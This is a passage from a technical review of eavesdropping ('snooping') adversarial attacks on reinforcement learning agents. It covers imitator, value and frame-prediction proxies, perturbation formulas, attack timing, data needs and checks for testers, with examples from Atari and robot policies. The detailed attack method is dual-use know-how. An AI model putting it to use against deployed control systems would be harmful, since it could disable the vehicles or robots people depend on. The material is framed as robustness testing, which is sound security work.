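Inkawhich and colleagues argue that the features that predict reward must correspond to the features the victim uses, because reward shaped the victim's policy. There is good reason to expect some overlap, since a DQN agent estimates the value of its chosen action, which is the quantity the assessor predicts, and PPO trains its agent to increase return. But the correspondence is not guaranteed, because a state's value can depend on things that have no bearing on the next action, such as the number of lives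 left, and it does not reveal which action is best. In the Seaquest example, the assessor's predictions depended less on the submarine and more on the objects around it that could bring reward.

The paper attributes the assessor's weaker attacks to the difficulty of its task. Sparse and variable rewards make the exact value of a state hard to predict, and the paper cites earlier evidence that better-performing models produce perturbations that transfer better.

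### What the added constant makes the attack do

Inkawhich and colleagues add a small constant c to a proxy's output, which keeps the gradient from being zero, but the sign of c also determines the attack's direction. They do not discuss the consequences, which can be derived from their formulas.

For the assessor, write V̂(x) for its prediction on the clean observation x. The label V̂(x) + c stays fixed while the attacker changes the input. A small c keeps the error in the squared part of the Huber loss, so

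∇ₓJ = −c ∇ₓV̂(x)

With a positive c, the L∞ perturbation is −ε · sign(∇ₓV̂(x)), which lowers the predicted value by about ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. A negative c would reverse the perturbation and raise the predicted value. The size of c has no effect on a single step.

Lowering the predicted value does not target any particular wrong action. Suppose the perturbation transfers perfectly to a DQN victim whose two best actions have values 5.0 and 4.8. If both values fall by 1, to 4.0 and 3.8, the victim still prefers the first action. If the first falls by 1 and the second by 0.7, the victim switches to the second, because 4.1 exceeds 4.0. The attack works only if the values of different actions fall by different amounts, and the assessor has no information about those differences.

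The psychic has one output fⱼ(x) for each predicted pixel. With the same c added to every output and a squared-error loss,

∇ₓJ = −2c Σⱼ ∇ₓfⱼ(x) = −2c ∇ₓ(Σⱼ fⱼ(x))

A positive c therefore lowers the sum of the predicted pixels, which darkens the predicted frame. This is an odd objective for an attacker, because moving the predicted paddle to the wrong place against a plain background darkens some pixels and brightens others by the same amount, leaving the sum unchanged. The attack therefore benefits from making bright objects fade, but not from making the psychic predict the wrong move. Fading could still harm a victim that needs to see the ball, but what the psychic has learned about the hidden action affects the attack only indirectly.

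This result holds for one step. In an iterative attack, the first step has already changed the predicted pixels when the second begins, and the errors differ from pixel to pixel. Once those changes are larger than c, the attack mostly amplifies them, whatever their direction. The assessor's direction is more stable because, with a positive c, each further step pushes the predicted value down as long as that value stays below the label.

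Another way to avoid a zero gradient is to start from a small random perturbation and then increase the change in the prediction. This is closer to the attack in the theory of Liang and colleagues, which uses the perturbation that changes the model's output most in any direction.

Another option is to train the proxy on a task whose true answer the attacker already has at the moment of attack. Andam and colleagues attack teams of agents with a network that predicts each agent's observation from its teammates' observations. The attacker has all of these observations and the prediction error is not zero, so the attacker can maximise it directly, which makes the agents' observations inconsistent with one another. An attacker using a psychic can't do this because a psychic predicts the next state, which doesn't exist until the victim has acted.

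Neither sign of c is obviously more harmful to the victim, so a tester should choose the sign before the attack or report both results. Choosing the more damaging sign afterward would use feedback that a strict snooping attacker doesn't have.

### Networks, training and the amount of eavesdropping

Inkawhich and colleagues build the assessor from the small convolutional network in the original DQN paper, replacing its action outputs with a single number. They chose an architecture different from the victims' to avoid assuming that the attacker knows what the victims use. The psychic is a scaled-down version of an existing Atari frame predictor that handled full-colour frames. It predicts the small grey frames that the victim receives.

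The attacker trains both proxies on the same schedule. It records the victim's play until it has 100,000 state-label pairs, then trains on them for 30 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 64. It repeats this with new recordings until it reaches 2.5 million training iterations. Inkawhich and colleagues report that this was much faster than training on each step as it arrived.

They do not give the total amount of play, but it can be estimated if one iteration means one batch:

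- One epoch takes 100,000 / 64 ≈ 1,563 batches, so 30 epochs take about 46,900.
- 2.5 million iterations then use about 53 recordings, or 5.3 million overheard steps.
- At 15 decisions per second, that is about 99 hours, or roughly four days of continuous play.

The rate of 15 choices per second comes from Oh and colleagues, who let the player choose once every four frames in a game that runs at 60 frames per second. The estimate also assumes that each buffer holds entirely new play and that the attacker listens to one victim in real time. If "iterations" meant overheard steps, the total would be 2.5 million, or a little under two days. A tester with a game emulator can collect either amount much faster, but a real attacker would have to wait for the victim to play.

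Later attacks used far less data, as the table shows. The last column counts the steps the attacker took in its own environment.

| Study | What the attacker trains | Recorded steps | Attacker's own steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues | Psychic or assessor | About 5.3 million (estimate) | None |
| Fan and colleagues | Dynamics model, safety constraint and surrogate agent | 6,000 in each simulated robot task | 12,000 |
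| Andam and colleagues | Predictor of one agent's observation from its teammates' | Usually 5,000, with strong results from 1,000 | None |

The roughly thousandfold gap does not mean that the later methods are a thousand times more efficient. An Atari observation has 28,224 numbers, while observations in the tasks Andam and colleagues used have 15 to 351 per agent. Each step in those tasks also yields one training example for every agent on the team. When Andam and colleagues varied the recording length from 1,000 to 100,000 steps, more data did not consistently help.

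It is also unclear whether a psychic or assessor needs 5.3 million steps. Inkawhich and colleagues used that many and do not report trying fewer. Oh and colleagues trained their frame predictors on about 500,000 frames per game, around nine hours of play, and passed over the same data many more times. Training proxies on recordings of several lengths and plotting the attack's damage against length would help estimate how long an attacker would have to listen.

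### Checks to make before attacking

A proxy can fail for reasons unrelated to the victim's robustness, and most of them are visible in the recordings. Inkawhich and colleagues do not report how accurately the psychic or assessor predicted, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of task and poor predictions each contributed to their weaker results.

The basic check on a proxy is its error on episodes it did not train on. Splitting by episode matters because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a random split of frames would put near-copies of the training data in the test set. Fan and colleagues train their dynamics model on 16 episodes and hold out 4. The error means little without a baseline. On a physical robot, their model's held-out squared error was 0.20, compared with 0.74 for repeating the last observation. For an assessor, the baseline can be a model that always predicts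 zero. Its mean squared error is about 1, because standardised returns have a variance of 1, and a useful assessor must do clearly better on new episodes.

A psychic is especially prone to repeating the last frame, because little changes on an Atari screen between decisions. One of Oh and colleagues' simple baselines produced Space Invaders frames almost identical to its last input. The tester can catch this by measuring the error only on pixels that changed, where a copying model makes all its mistakes. If the psychic predicts the full stack of four frames, the tester should also leave out the three that were already in the input.

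A perturbation that uniformly dims the newest frame is also a sign that the psychic is only copying that frame and has learned nothing about the game. If each predicted pixel equals the same pixel in the newest frame, the gradient of the summed prediction is 1 at every pixel of that frame and 0 elsewhere. With a positive constant, the L∞ attack then darkens the whole newest frame by ε and leaves the three older frames unchanged.

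A predicted frame can have low error on changed pixels even when the paddle or submarine is missing. Oh and colleagues had a DQN agent play from predicted frames instead of real ones. Over long predictions, the agent played much better with models that received actions, even though those models had only slightly lower squared error. They attributed this to better prediction of the controlled object. A tester can measure the error in the region around that object, as long as the result does not influence the training of a proxy that is supposed to be trained without knowledge of the game.

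The tester should count the rewards in the recording before training the assessor. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away contributes less than 0.01 to the return, so long stretches without reward give nearly constant targets. A victim that plays too well causes a similar problem. If it wins every point in Pong, the return depends mostly on how soon the next point will arrive. With a point every 100 steps, the return varies between about 0.58 and 1.58 until the game nears its end. The assessor can learn to predict this timing without learning what would make the victim lose.

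The attacker can also test whether a proxy's gradient is stable. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* finds that perturbations transfer better from models whose loss changes little when they train on a different sample of data, and that simpler models tend to have this property. To test this, the attacker can train two assessors on separate recordings and compare their gradients on the same observations. If the gradients differ, at least one must differ from the victim's. Matching gradients are weaker evidence, since both could be wrong in the same way.

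None of these checks can replace running the attack. Fan and colleagues found that corrupting the recordings raised some of their models' errors by up to a hundredfold without reliably stopping the attack, so a proxy that predicts poorly may still produce a damaging attack. But if a proxy fails the checks and its attack does little damage, the tester learns almost nothing about the victim's robustness, because the poor proxy could explain the result.

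## What overheard actions add

An attacker in SA records the action the victim takes in each state, so it can train a model on the victim's own task of choosing actions. Inkawhich and colleagues call this model an imitator. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a 2024 survey, finds imitation in most of the methods that adapt gradient attacks to cases where the attacker can't see inside the agent's network. An attacker in SRA, who also records rewards, can also estimate which moments are worth attacking.

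### The imitator

The imitator is a classifier with one output for each action. Inkawhich and colleagues give it the same small convolutional network as the assessor, but with a score for each action in place of the single predicted value. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one recorded step is

J(s, a) = −log p(a | s)

Here, a is the action the victim took, and p(a | s) is the probability the imitator assigned to it. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so training teaches the imitator to assign higher probabilities to the victim's actions.

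The attacker uses the imitator's most likely action as the label. No added constant is necessary, because this loss reaches zero only if the imitator is completely certain. If zₖ is the imitator's score for action k and a is its favourite, the gradient works out as

∇ₓJ = Σₖ≠ₐ pₖ ∇ₓ(zₖ − zₐ)

Each term raises an alternative action's score relative to the preferred action's, and the most likely alternatives count most. The attack is therefore directed at changing the action, whereas the assessor's attack only lowers a predicted value. A very confident imitator gives every alternative a tiny probability, and rounding can then distort or erase the gradient. A tester should check for this before concluding that a victim is robust.

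Inkawhich and colleagues describe the psychic as learning a noisy version of what the imitator learns directly. Of their three proxies, the imitator tended to have the Seaquest saliency map closest to the victim's, and imitators also produced the most effective attacks.

A single recorded action doesn't show how strongly the victim preferred it. A DQN victim that values its two best actions at 5.00 and 4.99 produces the same label as one that values them at 5.00 and 1.00. Xiao and colleagues kept this information by training their imitation on action values queried from the victim. On TORCS, a driving simulator, perturbations computed from that imitation did more damage than those from a separately trained agent. A PPO victim that samples its actions reveals more over time. If it moves up in 70% of similar states and stays still in the rest, the imitator can learn those proportions.

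If the victim's actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, the imitator is a regression model and the attacker again needs the added constant. With a positive constant, a single attack step always pushes the predicted angle in the same direction, such as left, whether or not that is dangerous at the time.

Like the other proxies' errors, the imitator's accuracy on held-out episodes should be compared with a baseline. If a victim stays still in 80% of frames, a model that always predicts "stay" is right 80% of the time, but its gradient is useless. Low accuracy can also be misleading, because several of Pong's six actions move the paddle the same way, and an imitator that confuses them may still be a good proxy.

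The tester can also count how often a perturbation changes the victim's action. Behzadan and Hsu use this measure to decide whether an attack on their imitation has transferred to the victim. If the action rarely changes, the perturbations aren't transferring. If it changes often but the score barely drops, the changed actions don't matter much in that game.

### Passive recordings and chosen queries

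Inkawhich and colleagues compare the imitator to the method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016). Both train a copy on the target's outputs and compute perturbations on the copy. But unlike Papernot's attacker, an eavesdropper can't choose the target's inputs.

Papernot and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that the company MetaMind hosted. It returned only a label for each image. The attacker started with a small set of images, asked the target to label them and trained a substitute. It then made a new image from each existing one:

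x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x))

F_y is the substitute's output for the label y that the target gave, and λ was 0.1. This moves each image in a direction that quickly changes the substitute's output, where another label from the target is most informative. The attacker labelled the new images with further queries, retrained the substitute and repeated the process. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

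| Starting images | Substitute's accuracy | Perturbed images the target misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 150 from a standard test set | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 that the researchers drew themselves | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The perturbations were large (ε = 0.3 in L∞ on pixels between 0 and 1), but attacks from a substitute that misclassified a third of ordinary digits were almost as effective as those from the more accurate one. The queries were meant to find where the target switches between labels rather than to make the substitute accurate.

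An eavesdropper can't search for those boundaries. Suppose an observation has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the victim moves up whenever x₁ is positive. In ordinary play the two features are always equal, perhaps because the victim keeps its paddle level with the ball. An imitator that relies entirely on x₂ predicts every recorded action correctly, but its gradient is perpendicular to the victim's. An attack based on that gradient changes only x₂, which doesn't affect the victim's action. An attacker who could query the victim would change one feature at a time and discover the mistake. Neither more recordings of the same kind nor the check on held-out episodes would reveal it, because the features are equal there too.

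This is an extreme case, and real recordings usually contain some variation that separates the features. But they never contain perturbed frames, so the imitator must extrapolate how the victim responds to the inputs the attack will use.

Passive recording has some advantages over querying. Every recorded input is one the victim actually encounters, whereas when Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise, the resulting substitutes failed to learn. An eavesdropper can also collect millions of labels without sending the victim anything unusual, while sending many queries can expose an attacker.

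Behzadan and Hsu train their imitator with Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, in which it first learns from recorded play and then trains in the environment. Their results, like those of Fan and colleagues, therefore don't show how well an imitator performs when trained only on recordings.

### Why timing matters

An attacker who perturbs every frame gives a defender every frame in which to notice. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed attacking only when the victim's choice matters. An episode of L steps offers 2ᴸ ways to choose which steps to attack, far too many to search, so they used a simple rule based on the victim's own outputs. For a DQN agent, it computes

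c(s) = maxₐ softmax(Q(s, a)) − minₐ softmax(Q(s, a))

and attacks when c(s) is at least a threshold β. For agents that learn action probabilities directly, the rule uses those probabilities. A large c means that the agent strongly prefers its best action to its worst. In their Pong example, a perturbation at step 84, with the ball close, changed the paddle's move from up to down and the agent missed. A perturbation at step 25, with the ball far away, cost it nothing.

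Across five Atari games, Lin and colleagues matched the effect of attacking every step while attacking an average of 25% of steps. At each chosen step, their white-box attack searched for a perturbation that would make the agent take its lowest-rated action. This gave it an advantage besides timing over the fast gradient method on an imitator, which only pushes the victim away from its highest-rated action.

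### Timing an attack from recordings

A snooping attacker can't read the victim's action values, and the imitator's probabilities are an unreliable substitute because they reflect how predictable an action is, not how much it matters. A DQN victim that assigns values of 5.00 and 4.99 to two actions always takes the first, so a well-trained imitator predicts it with near certainty and c comes out close to 1, although the choice makes little difference. The assessor alone can't supply the missing action values either, because it estimates the value of states, not actions.

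Inkawhich and colleagues solve this by adding an action-conditioned psychic, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The attacker can train it on recorded states and actions, and needs the rewards only for the assessor. At each step of the attack:

1. The action-conditioned psychic predicts the next state for every available action.
2. The assessor estimates the value of each predicted state.
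3. The attacker applies a softmax to these values and subtracts the smallest result from the largest, which gives c.
4. If c is at least β, the attacker perturbs the observation using whichever proxy it prefers. Otherwise it leaves the observation alone.

Take an invented Pong-like game with three actions and β = 0.3.

| Situation | Assessor's values (up, stay, down) | After the softmax | c | Attack? |
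|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball close to the paddle | 1.20, 0.10, −1.30 | 0.71, 0.24, 0.06 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Ball far away | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.03 | No |
| Ball far away, noisy assessor | 0.80, 0.25, −0.30 | 0.52, 0.30, 0.17 | 0.35 | Yes, wasted |

In the last row, the assessor rates "up" 0.5 too high and "down" 0.5 too low, and the attacker wastes a perturbation on a harmless moment. If the assessor had been wrong by 0.5 in the same direction for all three actions, c would still have been 0.03, because adding the same number to every value does not change a softmax. So the rule depends on small differences between predicted frames that may be identical except for the paddle's position. This could be a weak point for the assessor, since in Seaquest it focused less on the submarine than on the objects around it.

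The rule also measures the effect of only one wrong move. Suppose the ball will arrive in ten steps and the paddle needs four of them to reach it. One wrong move leaves plenty of time to recover, so c should be near zero, but a wrong move at every step would lose the point. Lin's rule has the same limitation, because an action value also assumes that the agent returns to its normal policy afterwards. In the snooping version, the value of the next state also excludes the reward for reaching it, so a point won or lost on the next step doesn't count toward c.

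β also needs to be chosen carefully, because the same value means different things for a DQN agent's raw action values and for an assessor trained on standardised returns, and because c tends to shrink as the number of actions grows. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises some earlier attacks for struggling to find critical frames and set suitable thresholds. A strict attacker can set β by computing c on its recordings and choosing the value that c exceeds in, say, 25% of the recorded states. That share may change once the attack begins, because the victim will reach different states, so the tester should report the share actually attacked.

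An attacker in SRA could also try to learn Q(s, a) directly. The survey describes one such method, Zhang and colleagues' Robust Sarsa, which learns the victim's action values from its trajectories without exploring. Either way, the attacker has to estimate the value of actions that the victim seldom or never took, and the recordings provide little evidence about them.

### What the timing test found

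Inkawhich and colleagues ran timed attacks for 30,000 steps against DQN and PPO victims, which at 15 decisions per second is about 33 minutes of play. They compared three attacks, all using the fast gradient method:

| Attack | When it perturbs | Source of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Snooped timing | When the assessor's values are far enough apart | Imitator |
| Random timing | At random steps | Imitator |
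| Surrogate timing | By Lin's rule, applied to a surrogate agent | Surrogate agent |

Snooped timing did much better than random timing but not as well as surrogate timing. The study's text gives this ranking without scores.

The comparison with random timing is more informative because both attacks use the imitator's gradient, so the difference comes from the choice of steps. It is good evidence that recordings alone contain some information about when a victim is vulnerable. The surrogate attack had better timing information and, according to Inkawhich and colleagues, stronger gradients too, so its lead doesn't show how much is lost by using snooped timing. A tester could measure that loss by adding a fourth attack that takes its timing from the surrogate and its gradient from the imitator. This attack would be a diagnostic and not a snooping attack, because it would need access to the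 environment.

Inkawhich and colleagues think noisy value predictions limit their method, and they expect less variable reward signals to improve it. They also point out that a surrogate agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, whereas the proxies are trained on data from only one policy. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not separate them. A better assessor would fix the noisy predictions but might not make up for the lack of trial and error.

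They expect timing to help most in paddle games such as Pong, which divide clearly into moments when the ball is approaching the paddle and moments when the agent's actions don't matter. Games with threats from several directions have fewer idle moments to skip, so timed attacks offer less improvement over random ones.

Xiao and colleagues provide some support for the underlying idea. They computed a single perturbation from a few early frames and applied it to all later ones. In the driving simulator TORCS, the attack was more effective when they used the frames whose action values varied most than when they used those whose values varied least. However, they used this variation to choose which frames to compute the perturbation from, not when to attack, and they relied on the victim's own action values.

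### Which attack to run first

If an attacker could plausibly overhear the victim's actions, a tester should start with the imitator and perturb every step. The imitator has the most direct training signal and needs no rewards, and perturbing every step at first rules out a badly chosen β as the cause of a poor result. Timed attacks are worth adding if the defender can notice perturbations, and they should always be run alongside a random-timing attack that perturbs the same share of steps.

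The imitator won't always be the strongest attack. Andam and colleagues trained one on 5,000 steps of observations and actions from teams of cooperating agents, and compared it with their two attacks that don't use actions. In 6 of 10 food-gathering tasks, at least one of those two attacks matched or beat the imitator. Their observation-predicting attack also beat it at many budgets in five of six StarCraft scenarios. The two action-free attacks exploit the agents' need to agree with one another, so the result may not carry over to a single victim, and 5,000 steps may be too few to train a good imitator. Still, a tester who has already recorded data for an imitator can use it to train a psychic with little extra effort, and can also train an assessor if the recordings include rewards.

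SR results apply only to systems that hide their actions. Encrypting the commands to a vehicle does not hide them if anyone watching can see it brake and turn. If a tester using SR fails to harm such a vehicle, the tester has learned little about its safety, because a real attacker would record what the vehicle did and train a model to imitate it.

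## How much damage the proxies did to Atari agents

Inkawhich and colleagues measured how many points trained Atari agents lose when an attacker perturbs every observation using a proxy's gradient. The imitator did about as much damage as a surrogate agent trained in the victim's own game, while the assessor and psychic usually did less. The paper plots the scores as curves, with no numbers in the text, so the ranking of the proxies is clearer than the size of the gaps.

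The victims were DQN and PPO agents trained on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, for eight combinations of algorithm and game. Every victim took the usual stack of four grayscale frames as input. The DQN victims used the 2015 version of the algorithm, whose network is larger than the 2013 network that the imitator and assessor used.

### Training the victims on noise first

Before running any attack, Inkawhich and colleagues added uniform random noise to the observations of ordinary agents. Small amounts cut the agents' scores significantly. This was a problem for the experiment, because if random noise alone hurts an agent, the damage from a proxy's perturbation isn't evidence that the attack transferred.

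The researchers suspect that ordinary agents overfit to Atari's unusually clean frames, which have none of the noise, occlusion or lighting changes found in photographs. They therefore trained new agents on observations with added uniform noise and attacked only those agents. The new agents withstood noise better and scored about as well as ordinary agents on clean frames.

Other studies suggest that the amount of noise matters a lot. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, added noise to a Pong agent trained with A3C, an earlier policy-learning algorithm. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel made little difference, but noise of 0.05 or more did severe damage. They drew the noise from between 0 and the stated maximum, which also brightened the whole frame and may account for some of the harm. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement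 Learning* (2021) reports results for smaller amounts of noise on agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. Noise of 0.008 left a perfect Pong score intact and 0.006 did no harm in Qbert, but 0.014 cut the average Space Invaders score from 634 to 459. Inkawhich and colleagues used a budget of 0.03 in their illustration, which falls between the harmless and severe levels for Pong.

The damage may also depend on the victim's algorithm. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan et al., 2018) tested agents from seven algorithms by adding increasingly strong Gaussian noise to their observations. Agents that learn a policy directly lost a smaller share of their score than agents that learn action values, as DQN does. The comparison is hard to interpret because the value-based agents had higher scores to begin with.

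Training on noise may also make the victim harder to attack. When Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent on noise, it became more resistant to the fast gradient method as well. If the same is true of DQN and PPO, Inkawhich and colleagues attacked unusually resistant agents, and their results understate the danger to ordinary ones. But Kos and Song call their results preliminary, and they tested only one game and one algorithm.

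It is also unclear how completely the noise training solved the original problem, because the text does not give the size of the training noise. An agent trained on noise of 0.01 may still be fragile at 0.03. A tester who copies this design should use training noise at least as large as the largest attack budget, and should report both. The tester should also attack the agent actually in use, since a real attacker would face that agent.

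### The attack on every step

The attacker perturbed every observation in an episode, and the researchers added up the victim's reward. They averaged this total over 10 episodes and repeated the test at five perturbation budgets in each of the two norms. They used both the one-step fast gradient method and the momentum method.

For reference, the curves include the score of a policy that picks actions at random and the damage from a surrogate agent. The attacker trains this surrogate, a model identical to the victim, in the victim's environment. With eight victims, two norms, five budgets and four sources of gradients, the one-step method alone requires 320 average scores, or 3,200 episodes.

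| Source of the gradient | Damage to the victims | Explanation that Inkawhich and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Comparable to the surrogate in all four games | It is the most direct copy of the victim's policy |
| Assessor | Generally needs a larger budget to match the surrogate and imitator | The exact value of a state is hard to predict |
| Psychic | Generally weaker than the surrogate and imitator, but about equal to them in Breakout | It learns the victim's actions only indirectly, and Breakout's next frame is predictable |

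The imitator's result matters most for security. Keeping the game private prevents an attacker from training a surrogate agent, but in these tests it did little to protect victims once the attacker could record their actions. The surrogate did have a clear advantage in the timed attacks, where the attacker doesn't perturb every step and so has to know which moments matter.

The paper calls the surrogate an "upper-bound" baseline, which is too strong. An attacker with the victim's own gradients could do more damage, and the experiment includes no such white-box attack. An imitator that matches the surrogate does as well as an attacker with access to the environment, but it may not have found the worst perturbation within the budget.

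The assessor needs a larger perturbation budget (ε) to do the same damage, so a tester should report the budget each attack needs. One convenient measure is the smallest ε that brings the victim's score halfway from its normal level to that of random play. Readers can then see when one attack needs twice the ε of another, even if both ruin the victim's score at the largest budget.

### Why the assessor might be weaker

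Inkawhich and colleagues offer plausible explanations for the ranking but test none of them. If the assessor did worse only because value is hard to predict, training it better would make its attacks much more effective. But if it did worse because lowering a predicted value doesn't necessarily change the victim's action, better training might not help.

A tester who owns a PPO victim can separate these explanations by computing perturbations that lower the victim's own value estimate, since PPO trains a value function alongside the policy. If these perturbations do great damage, the problem is probably the assessor's poor predictions. If they do little, predicting value is a poor basis for an attack in that game. A snooping attacker could not run this test because it requires white-box access to the victim.

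### Why the psychic did well in Breakout

Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the psychic's success in Breakout to the game's deterministic transitions. They argue that the current frame fully determines the next one, whereas other games contain elements outside the agent's control, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong. A psychic that predicts Breakout well has therefore learned the victim's policy.

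This argument needs care because Breakout's next frame also depends on the victim's action, so the frame is predictable only if the action is. Also, an opponent that follows a fixed program isn't random merely because the agent doesn't control it. A simpler version of the explanation is that little moves in Breakout except the ball and the paddle, so most of what a psychic must learn to predict also matters to the victim.

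Breakout scores may also be unusually easy to ruin, which would bring the different attacks closer together. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* provides figures for the fast gradient method at an L2 budget of 1.5. Its transferred attacks came from surrogates trained in the environment with other algorithms. Each score is an average over 10 runs:

| Game and victim | No attack | Victim's own gradient | Surrogate's gradient |
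|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, DQN | 355.83 | 34.30 | 118.32 |
| Breakout, PPO | 426.58 | 40.56 | 130.26 |
| Pong, DQN | 19.83 | −20.31 | 18.38 |
| Pong, PPO | 21.00 | −19.56 | 20.26 |

The transferred attack cut Breakout scores by about two-thirds but barely affected Pong. Some of that difference may come from how the games are scored. A hypothetical Breakout victim that returns the ball 99% of the time, earns one point per return and has five lives would average 5 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 495 points. If an attack lowered its return rate to 97%, the average would fall to about 162, a loss of 67%. In Pong, play continues until one side has 21 points. If a victim's chance of winning each point fell from 99% to 97%, its average winning margin would fall only from about 20.8 to 20.4 points.

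A psychic could approximate the victim's gradient poorly and still do a lot of damage in Breakout. If several attacks push the score close to its minimum, their results will look similar there even if some proxies are better than others. Counting how often each attack changes the victim's action would help show whether the damage comes from a good psychic or from a score that drops easily.

### What the saliency maps can support

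Inkawhich and colleagues' saliency maps for Seaquest are consistent with the ranking of the attacks. The surrogate's map was very similar to the victim's, and among the proxies, the imitator's tended to be closest.

On a Pong frame, the L2 perturbations from both the imitator and the assessor looked much like the surrogate's, yet the assessor generally needed a larger budget to do the same damage. Visual resemblance therefore can't be enough to predict how well an attack will work. The perturbations may differ in the signs and relative sizes of their pixel changes in ways that aren't visible in the image, or the one frame may be unrepresentative.

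The maps by themselves are only suggestive, and the experiment would have allowed a much better test. The researchers had access to both models in all 24 pairs of proxy and victim (three proxies for each of eight victims). They could have measured the cosine between the two models' gradients over many frames and checked whether attacks did more damage in pairs with a higher cosine. A strong relationship would have supported their central hypothesis, that a proxy works when it uses the input in the same way as the victim.

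### Why momentum didn't help

Against game-playing agents, the momentum method was unimpressive compared with the one-step method. Inkawhich and colleagues had expected it to transfer much better, as it had between image classifiers.

They attribute this to overfitting to the proxy. For example, suppose the victim's loss always has gradient (1, 0.5) and the budget is 0.1 in L∞. The proxy's gradient is (1, 0.2) at the clean observation but (0.1, −0.6) halfway through the attack.

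- The one-step attack raises both inputs by 0.1, and the victim's loss rises by 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.
- A two-step attack with decay factor μ = 1 first raises both inputs by 0.05. The second gradient then reverses the running direction for the second input, so the final change is (0.1, 0). The victim's loss rises by only 0.10.

The second step follows curvature in the proxy's loss that the victim's loss doesn't have. Inkawhich and colleagues think such differences are common because proxies train on different losses from their victims. Surrogate agents share the victim's objective, so for them the researchers point to the variability of reinforcement learning data as the cause. Two agents that learn from their own play may end up with less similar networks than two classifiers that learn from the same images.

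The experiment tests neither idea, and there is some evidence that transfer is not the only explanation. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares one-step and ten-step attacks on A2C agents, both using the victim's own gradients. Outside Pong, where nearly every attack produced the lowest possible score, the one-step version left the victim with a lower average score in 8 of 12 comparisons. In Qbert, for example, one pair of attacks reduced the score from 13,564 to 168 with one step and to 437 with ten. These attacks could not overfit to the wrong model, because they used the victim's own network. The extra steps may just be better at raising a loss that is a poor measure of lost points.

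*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* reports contrary evidence. EDGE, an attack that optimises each perturbation repeatedly, transferred far better than the fast gradient method and reduced the Pong DQN victim's score to −9.22. But EDGE also chooses which moments to attack, and its perturbations had a significantly higher mean squared error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra optimisation.

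The implementation could also matter. Inkawhich and colleagues describe the momentum attack as the one-step formula with the running direction in place of the gradient, and they do not give the number of steps or the step size. If the formula is meant literally, every step has size ε, and the attack would exceed its budget unless they clipped the result. A tester can check for overfitting by recording the proxy's loss and the victim's action after each step. If the loss keeps rising while the victim's action changes in fewer and fewer frames, the attack is overfitting. This check belongs after the attack, because a snooping attacker could not use the results to choose the number of steps.

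### How far to trust the ranking

The broad result is believable because the imitator came close to the surrogate in all four games. The finer comparisons are less certain because 10-episode averages are imprecise in games with variable scores. The unattacked Space Invaders agent in the 2021 study averaged 634 points with a spread of 148. If that spread is the standard deviation between episodes, the difference between two 10-episode averages has a standard error of √2 × 148 / √10 ≈ 66 points. A gap of less than about 130 points, a fifth of the unattacked agent's average, could easily be due to chance.

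Results also vary between training runs, and more episodes would not remove that variation. An unlucky run can produce a fragile victim or a poor proxy, which then biases every episode that uses it. Inkawhich and colleagues do not describe repeating the experiment with separately trained victims. Three training runs per game would be a reasonable minimum, as it was for each algorithm that Such and colleagues trained.

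The paper also tests only four games, and they are not especially varied. In two of them, Pong and Breakout, the player moves a paddle to meet a ball. The paper has no table of scores, so other researchers have to estimate them from the curves to compare new results. It does not link to the attack code either. A useful replication would publish the score of every episode, along with the budgets, the training noise and the accuracy of each proxy.

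### Replications and newer victims

No independent replication of the experiment appears to have been published by October 2026. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* covers all four games, but its attacker trains surrogates in the environment and uses no psychic or assessor. For three of its four Seaquest victims, the average scores under the transferred and white-box versions of the fast gradient attack are also identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

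Its Pong results still show that a surrogate can be a weak baseline. The transferred attacks left a PPO victim with 20.26 points out of 21, so a proxy could match them while doing very little damage. Inkawhich and colleagues gave their surrogate the same algorithm and architecture as the victim, which probably made it harder to match. A report that a proxy "matches the surrogate" should include how much damage the surrogate did.

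Other researchers have kept parts of the approach but given the attacker more access. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) trains a separate proxy to imitate each member of a victim team. Its training method, adversarial imitation, normally requires the proxies to act in the environment, as the surrogate of Fan and colleagues does.

The victims use older algorithms, DQN from 2013 and PPO from 2017, and a small network that plays one Atari game is very different from a current robot controller. *SEBA* (2025) attacks more recent agents that control simulated robots from images, and describes itself as the first study of black-box attacks on agents of that kind. But it queries the victim while training the attack, so its results don't show how well snooping attacks would work on those agents.

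There is better evidence that attacks still transfer between newer types of policy. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) reports attacks on policies that learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, including diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. When perturbations computed on one type of policy were used against another, the largest reductions in success on three robot tasks were 88%, 99% and 100%. A natural next experiment would be to train an imitator on recordings of such a policy and use it as the proxy, because the victim and the proxy would both have learned by copying actions.

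## Checking the attack against noise, fixed rules and methods that need no proxy

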